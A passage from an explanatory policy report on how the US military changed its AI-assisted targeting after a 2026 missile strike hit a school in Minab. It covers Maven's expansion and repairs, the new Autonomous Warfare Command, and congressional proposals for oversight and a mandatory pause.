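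The rule about need and alternatives comes from the same cases it explains, so it would fit them even if it were wrong. Once a weapon has become famous, it is also easy to overestimate how much the military needed it. The Predator, for example, looks indispensable partly because the Air Force bought so many.

Dramatic cases are also easier to remember. Of the 126 systems DOT&E reported on to Congress from 1983 to 2004, it found 36 less than suitable, for example because they were unreliable or hard to maintain. It warned that more such systems were reaching the field anyway. Suppose the services had canceled 3 of the 36. A historian who remembered those 3 and only 3 of the others would think that half of the unsuitable systems were canceled, when the true share was about 8 percent.

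Researchers could use the full list for a better test. They would rate the need for each system and the alternatives to it using documents written before the system was tested, and only then look up how many the services bought. They could also check whether an independent assessment made cancellation more likely, as it seems to have done for the Sergeant York. This question is more pressing since the Pentagon ordered deep cuts to its testing office in 2025.

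Money and institutional rivalry, rather than failure, could also explain some outcomes. The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *How The Navy Failed DASH* blames a struggle for control within the Navy, though the foundation has an interest in defending the helicopter. Aquila's rising cost and expanding requirements would have put that program at risk even with better test results.

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Schneider and Macdonald argue that beliefs strongly influence which unmanned systems the United States buys. According to Coventry's (2026) review, these include the beliefs that whoever adopts a new technology first will win and that the public will not tolerate casualties. In another review, Rhodes notes that a system needs more than good test results to get funding. If so, a failure may simply give opponents an argument against a program they already disliked.

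The historian Thomas Ehrhard, who wrote *Air Force UAVs* (2010), disputes the popular claim that Air Force pilots blocked drones to protect their jobs. He found that the Air Force had invested heavily in drones since the 1950s, often in secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him calling drones "a cyclical phenomenon", with periods of great interest followed by decline. A crash shortly before a decline can look like its cause even if interest was already fading.

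These histories are hard to apply to decision aids, mainly because most of the failures were easy to see, while a wrong target proposal can go unnoticed. Armed forces may therefore respond even less to the mistakes of decision aids than they did to those of drones and robots.

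## What the US military changed after Minab

The Pentagon was already expanding its use of AI quickly when its missiles hit the school in Minab on February 28, 2026, so growth after that date does not show that it ignored the strike. A better test is whether it departed from its earlier plans.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first warfighting force" with seven priority projects, according to the technology site 3DTested. One of them, Agent Network, would use AI in carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on January 9 Hegseth told his department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

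The Pentagon had also been cutting safeguards. A program begun in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). About 200 people had once worked on it, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Centcom later refilled a few of the posts it had cut from its own civilian harm team, but the article gives no date for this, so it may not have been a response to Minab.

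### Maven becomes permanent

On March 9, nine days after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it formal status and its own long-term funding. DefenseScoop obtained his memo and reported on it in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network.

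The decision was probably already well under way, though its timing looks defiant. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group POGO, told DefenseScoop she had expected the decision because the Pentagon had spent the previous year expanding Maven's deployments and contracts. The ceiling on Palantir's contract had risen from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025. Still, Feinberg did not wait for the investigation, which Hegseth announced four days later.

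Maven's new status as a program of record could affect human supervision in two ways. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said Maven had lacked formal training because the military services don't organize it until a system is a program of record. Its users may therefore become better at questioning it. But a former senior defense official said commanders could also expand Maven's role and start directing strikes from the platform, instead of using it to find targets that people then review.

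The table combines figures from DefenseScoop, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

| Maven | Before the strike | After the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 20,000 in May 2025 | Roughly 80,000 by mid-2026 (an estimate) |
| Combatant commands | 5 under the first contract, in 2024 | All 11 by September |
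| Money | Contract ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | $2.3 billion requested for fiscal 2027, shared with another platform |
| Uses | Mainly intelligence and operations | Expanding to logistics, readiness and budgeting |

The estimate of 80,000 users doesn't show how people reacted to Minab, because CSIS calculated it from the May 2025 figure using Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. At that rate, Maven would have had about 57,000 users by the end of February, so most of the increase would have come before the strike. Some or all of the additional commands may also have joined before it.

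Maven can also gain users without gaining trust. According to DefenseScoop, the Marine Corps has ordered its units to file situation reports through a new app inside Maven, so marines who distrust Maven's target detections will still be counted as users.

The Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's Claude, a major component of Maven, because Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The decision was not a response to Minab. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Officials later planned to move all classified AI work to other companies' models by October. The Pentagon was willing to accept serious disruption to its targeting software during a war to remove a supplier's limits on how the software could be used.

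### Centcom's repairs

Centcom made the changes that most clearly address the failure in Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes to Maven made by Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened how it reviews and refreshes planned targets before a strike. According to Keating, Palantir's upgrades are meant to make Maven review its underlying intelligence again before it recommends anything.

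If the new version had been in use before Minab and worked as intended, Maven might have compared the official database's entry for a naval facility with recent images and public listings, found a school at the same location and flagged the conflict. An analyst might then have looked at the evidence and agreed, and a commander might have taken the site off the list.

Maven would do only the comparison. Pentagon officials say that it can't select or remove targets on its own, and it also can't correct the official database. If nobody corrected the entry after the analyst's review, a headquarters that used the database without the new checks could make the same mistake. The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both the database and its delayed replacement, did not directly address the flaws or the delay when Bloomberg asked about them.

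The tightened procedure may matter more than the software, because senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old records before the war and could bypass a new flag just as easily. A rule requiring an analyst to look at a recent image before anyone approves a fixed target would be much harder to ignore. Centcom has not published its procedure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains such a rule.

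The pace of strikes fell after the first day, which should have left more time for checks. The fall does not show that Centcom became more cautious, because a campaign normally begins with a long list of targets prepared in advance. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, or about 400 a day after more than 1,000 on the first. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports that retired General Michael Kurilla, who ran Centcom before the war, said in April that its system could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours and that his successor was improving it daily.

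### The chance of a repeat

No official has published an estimate of how likely another such strike is. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that old or wrong intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes despite the changes, according to The Yeshiva World's summary. An analyst at Special Operations Command produced the false report on the Chinese ship. The command's head, Admiral Frank Bradley, has said more generally that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

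The number of targets makes their worry reasonable. If each target had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a crowded civilian building that every reviewer missed, the chance of at least one such strike over 13,000 targets would be about 73 percent. Software that halved the risk per target would lower that chance to about 48 percent. These rates are invented, but they show why better checking might not prevent another Minab if the military keeps attacking so many targets.

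### Does machine checking fix the problem or deepen it?

The case for Centcom's approach of using more AI is that it would fix the fault behind the strike, which was the military's failure to connect information that already existed. The school had a website, and Albergotti argues that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. Analysts did not have time to recheck every record before the war, but software can search all of them.

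Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but argues that AI can amplify such failures and make them routine by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. Before the strike, some staff had reportedly expected Maven to catch stale data, which it did not do. Maven now checks for inconsistencies, which gives staff a better reason to stop doing so themselves.

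Which effect is larger depends mostly on what analysts do with the targets Maven does not flag. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian buildings, and analysts would find 6 of them without the new check, leaving 14. If Maven flags 16 of the 20 and analysts handle every flag correctly, only 4 remain, even if nobody looks at the other targets. But if Maven flags only 4 and analysts stop checking the rest, 16 remain, 2 more than without the check.

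Minab was an easy case for software because the school had left so many traces online. A new clinic in an unmarked house would be much harder to find. An enemy could also list a weapons depot as a school on a public map, which would cause Maven to raise more false alarms. Analysts who kept dismissing these might eventually dismiss a valid warning.

The argument for machine checking is stronger for the fault in Minab, because more human review of the same database would probably have missed the school again. The argument about reliance is a good reason not to replace human reviewers with the software. Analysts could examine a random sample of unflagged targets and record how many mistakes they find, which would show both what Maven misses and whether people are still checking targets themselves. The published descriptions of Centcom's changes do not mention such a sample.

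### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. His reasons include cheap computing and the spread of low-cost precision weapons, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The story's main example of why this matters is the war in Ukraine.

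The idea predates September, since the Senate Armed Services Committee had recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems in June. The new command is mainly about buying and using drones, not about software that proposes targets. It shows that the Pentagon wants more autonomous systems, but it is weak evidence of how Pentagon leaders judged Maven after Minab.

Planning for the Autonomous Warfare Command has continued. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set deadlines of January 7 for sending Trump a nominee to lead the command and October 1, 2027, for reaching initial capability. The officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the legislation they wanted.

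Sources disagree about how much a new combatant command would need Congress. Vincent writes that creating one requires authorization in law. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the planned budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation.

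Money is the larger obstacle. The administration had requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is supposed to help launch the command. It put the request in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that it was doubtful the bill would pass. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported that White House budget director Russell Vought acknowledged on December 5 that the bill would probably not pass, but still hoped to find the money another way.

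The Senate's regular spending bill would give the group an additional $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 6 percent of the original request. Support in the annual defense policy bill also looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

Mark Cancian, a CSIS adviser quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, points out that combatant commands normally operate forces rather than buy equipment. He thinks an agency like the one for missile defense would suit the purpose better. If the command is late or smaller than planned, the likely reasons are therefore money and organization, which also held back the Replicator drone program.

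### Pressure to slow down

By early December, none of the outside demands for restraint had produced a binding rule.

| Pressure | Date in 2026 | Request or finding | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters from Democrats in Congress | March | Answers about the strike and AI | No |
| Inspector general's review | May | Weakened work on civilian harm | No |
| House and Senate defense bills | June | Limits, records and incident reports | Not yet law |
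| Proposal for a mandatory pause | July | Suspend the system after grave harm | No |
| Congressional hearing | September 16 | Human approval may not be enough | No |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | US failure to verify the target | No |

More than 120 House Democrats and 46 Democratic senators signed the March letters, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The Democrats were in the minority and could not force the Pentagon to answer. The same month, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform, compensation and, where appropriate, prosecutions. An inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order the Pentagon to make them, and the UN mission had no power over the Pentagon either.

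Witnesses at the September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hegseth, by contrast, had told senators in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Both can be true, since the law makes commanders responsible for a strike but, as Lyngaas explains, sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in preparing it.

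Congress had passed some AI requirements before the strike. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold list nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, including a steering committee on advanced AI and a common framework for assessing the Defense Department's models. Many were meant to speed up AI adoption.

The bills for fiscal 2027 would go further. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to target selection and mission planning. The directive would then cover decision aids like Maven, which it may not cover now. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change".

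The Senate committee's version would require ways for people to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The records could have helped investigators find out whether Maven's recommendation influenced the people who reviewed the school. The repository could have included the case of the Chinese ship, which the public learned about only because officials talked to reporters. The committee wanted to regulate the technology rather than halt it, and also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

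The committee also adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly to stop the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, and that Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war. The amendment would prevent full automation, but it would not by itself have prevented the mistaken strike on the school, because people took part in that decision.

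As of mid-November, both chambers still had to agree on a final bill. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the future of both the bill and defense spending as uncertain.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's AI provisions are largely based, is in line to lead the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committees can demand documents and witnesses without Trump's agreement, so the investigation's findings may become public before any new law passes. Palantir seems to be preparing for this Congress. TIME's *Palantir's New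 Pitch* (2026) links the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians to the political challenge it expects in Washington.

### A mandatory pause

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson makes the most direct proposal for slowing down. He borrows from software engineering, where a team may stop releasing new versions once a service has failed more than an agreed amount. The military would temporarily suspend the AI system in similar missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approvals, and the Pentagon would publicly explain the system's role. Hudson notes that the House bill does not require such a pause, and that the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI when its reliability is in doubt.

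Such a rule might not have fixed the problem in Minab. If Centcom had switched off Maven but kept attacking fixed sites from the same database, the old records would have remained and analysts would have had less help finding them. Pausing strikes on sites that nobody had checked recently would better address the known causes. Officials would also need a fast way to judge whether evidence is credible, because an enemy could make false claims to trigger a pause.

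The requirement for a public explanation is easier to defend. The Pentagon had its investigators' results in April but had released nothing by late November. A deadline would have let Congress consider the findings before it wrote its bills, and let other commands check whether they had the same problem.

### Other armed forces

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that his department was working with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few NATO and Asian allies to help them avoid mistakes it had already made. He was speaking about AI adoption in general, and Defense One's account of his remarks does not mention Minab. NATO allies also use Maven, according to CSIS, so they could benefit from the same software fixes or come to rely on it in the same way.

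None of these accounts mentions an ally or rival that changed its plans because of the strike. This is only weak evidence that none did, because most of the accounts are about the United States, and an armed force can tighten a targeting rule without announcing it. Allies that use Maven would be the best place to look first. If they adopted the new checks, their procedures might show whether they also changed what a person must verify before approving a target.
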